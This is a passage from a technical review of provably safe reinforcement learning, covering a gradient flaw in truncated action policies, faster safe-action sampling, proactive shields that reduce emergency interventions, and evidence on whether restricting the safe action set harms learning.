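The distributional mask in these experiments also had a mathematical flaw. PPO needs the gradient of the logarithm of the policy's density, which for a truncated policy is

$$\nabla\log\pi^r(a|s) = \nabla\log\pi(a|s) - \nabla\log Z.$$

The researchers left out the last term because they could not calculate its gradient, but omitting it can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the cart's policy has mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2, and the mask removes everything above 0.2. The executed actions then average about 0.095. If an action of 0.15 earns an unexpectedly high reward, the policy should shift towards larger actions. But the gradient of the first term with respect to the mean is $(0.15-0.4)/0.2^2 = -6.25$, which shifts the policy towards smaller ones. The missing term adds about 7.6, which makes the total positive and shifts the policy towards larger actions.

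Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) estimate this term in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. If the safe action set is a box and the policy draws each command independently, $Z$ has an exact formula. For other convex sets, they approximate $Z$ by calculating it for a box inside the set, a box around the set, or a mixture of the two.

They also make drawing actions faster. The program first makes up to 100 ordinary draws from the policy, a limit that keeps a long search from stalling the agent, and starts the random walk only if none of them is safe. For the quadrotor's strip, a policy centred on (0.8, −0.4) with a standard deviation of 0.3 would need about 115 draws on average to find a safe action, so the program would fall back on the walk about 42 per cent of the time.

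The researchers trained PPO and SAC on a 2D navigation task, a 3D navigation task and the planar quadrotor. Agents that used the exact formula for boxes clearly outperformed those that ignored $Z$. For other shapes, agents that ignored $Z$ failed on both navigation tasks, but with PPO on the quadrotor they slightly outperformed agents that estimated $Z$.

The outer box often led to the best policies, even though the mixture was the most accurate in a separate test with two to six dimensions. The researchers suspect that very small values of $Z$ cause numerical problems, which the outer box avoids by overestimating $Z$. This advantage may not carry over to other sets. The smallest box around the walker's ball-shaped power limit is the entire action space, so an estimate based on it would not account for the limit.

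### Fewer emergency stops

A shield can keep a robot safe and still make it unpleasant to work with. The robot 10 metres from the wall, for example, chooses an acceleration every half second. Suppose a shield checks ten times a second whether the robot could continue for another tenth of a second and still stop before the wall. If the agent proposes full throttle, the shield lets the robot speed up for 0.2 seconds and then brakes fully for the remaining 0.3.

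*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) describes two ways to avoid such jolts. Both check in advance that the robot can complete the whole action and then stop safely. The robot would then reject full throttle immediately but accept coasting. The original shield keeps running, so a mistake in the advance check cannot make the robot unsafe.

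If an action fails the advance check, proactive replacement tests a limited number of random actions and executes the first that passes. If none passes, it executes a neutral action such as zero, and the shield may still have to step in. Proactive projection instead aims for a reachable position close to the one the agent intended. It follows the straight line from the robot's current position towards the end of the checked movement as long as the path is clear.

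Penalties for shield interventions are harder to tune than the Munich benchmark suggests. In a navigation task from Safety Gym, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the shield acted. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent avoided the shield above all else and performed much worse. Thumm and colleagues report that their own methods performed well with few interventions and no safety violations, both in Safety Gym and in a task where a robot arm works alongside a person.

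### Whether a smaller set hurts

A restriction can speed up learning by removing useless actions. If 1 per cent of the action space is useful and the safe action set covers a quarter of the space, including all the useful actions, random exploration within it finds a useful action four times as often. This may be why agents with the masks earned much more reward from the start of training, and why ordinary PPO never learned to fly the 3D quadrotor. In the Munich benchmark, filtered agents converged about as fast as unfiltered ones or faster. However, Krasowski and colleagues note that an agent that never tries unsafe actions may learn less about how the system behaves.

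Most of this evidence comes from tasks that suit a filter. A hovering drone is both safest and most highly rewarded near its target, so the safe set contains nearly everything the agent needs. The experiments also overlap, since Matthias Althoff of the Technical University of Munich co-wrote all six papers discussed here and several use the same pendulum and quadrotor tasks. The walker task better tests a restriction that conflicts with the reward. PPO scored 2,178 without the power limit, 12 per cent more than with the ray mask, although individual runs varied by much more than that.

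A filter can give poor results for reasons other than a safe set that is too small. On the energy task, PPO's reward was slightly better with projection than without a filter, but over a hundred times worse with the ray mask. Both filters used the same safe states, so the difference must come mainly from how they changed the actions.

Isolating the effect of the safe set's size requires comparing sets of different sizes on the same task with the same type of filter. Feng and colleagues' comparison of fixed and updated bounds, described earlier, comes close to this. Agents earned more reward with the larger sets in all four tasks, so the smaller sets hurt performance in those tasks.
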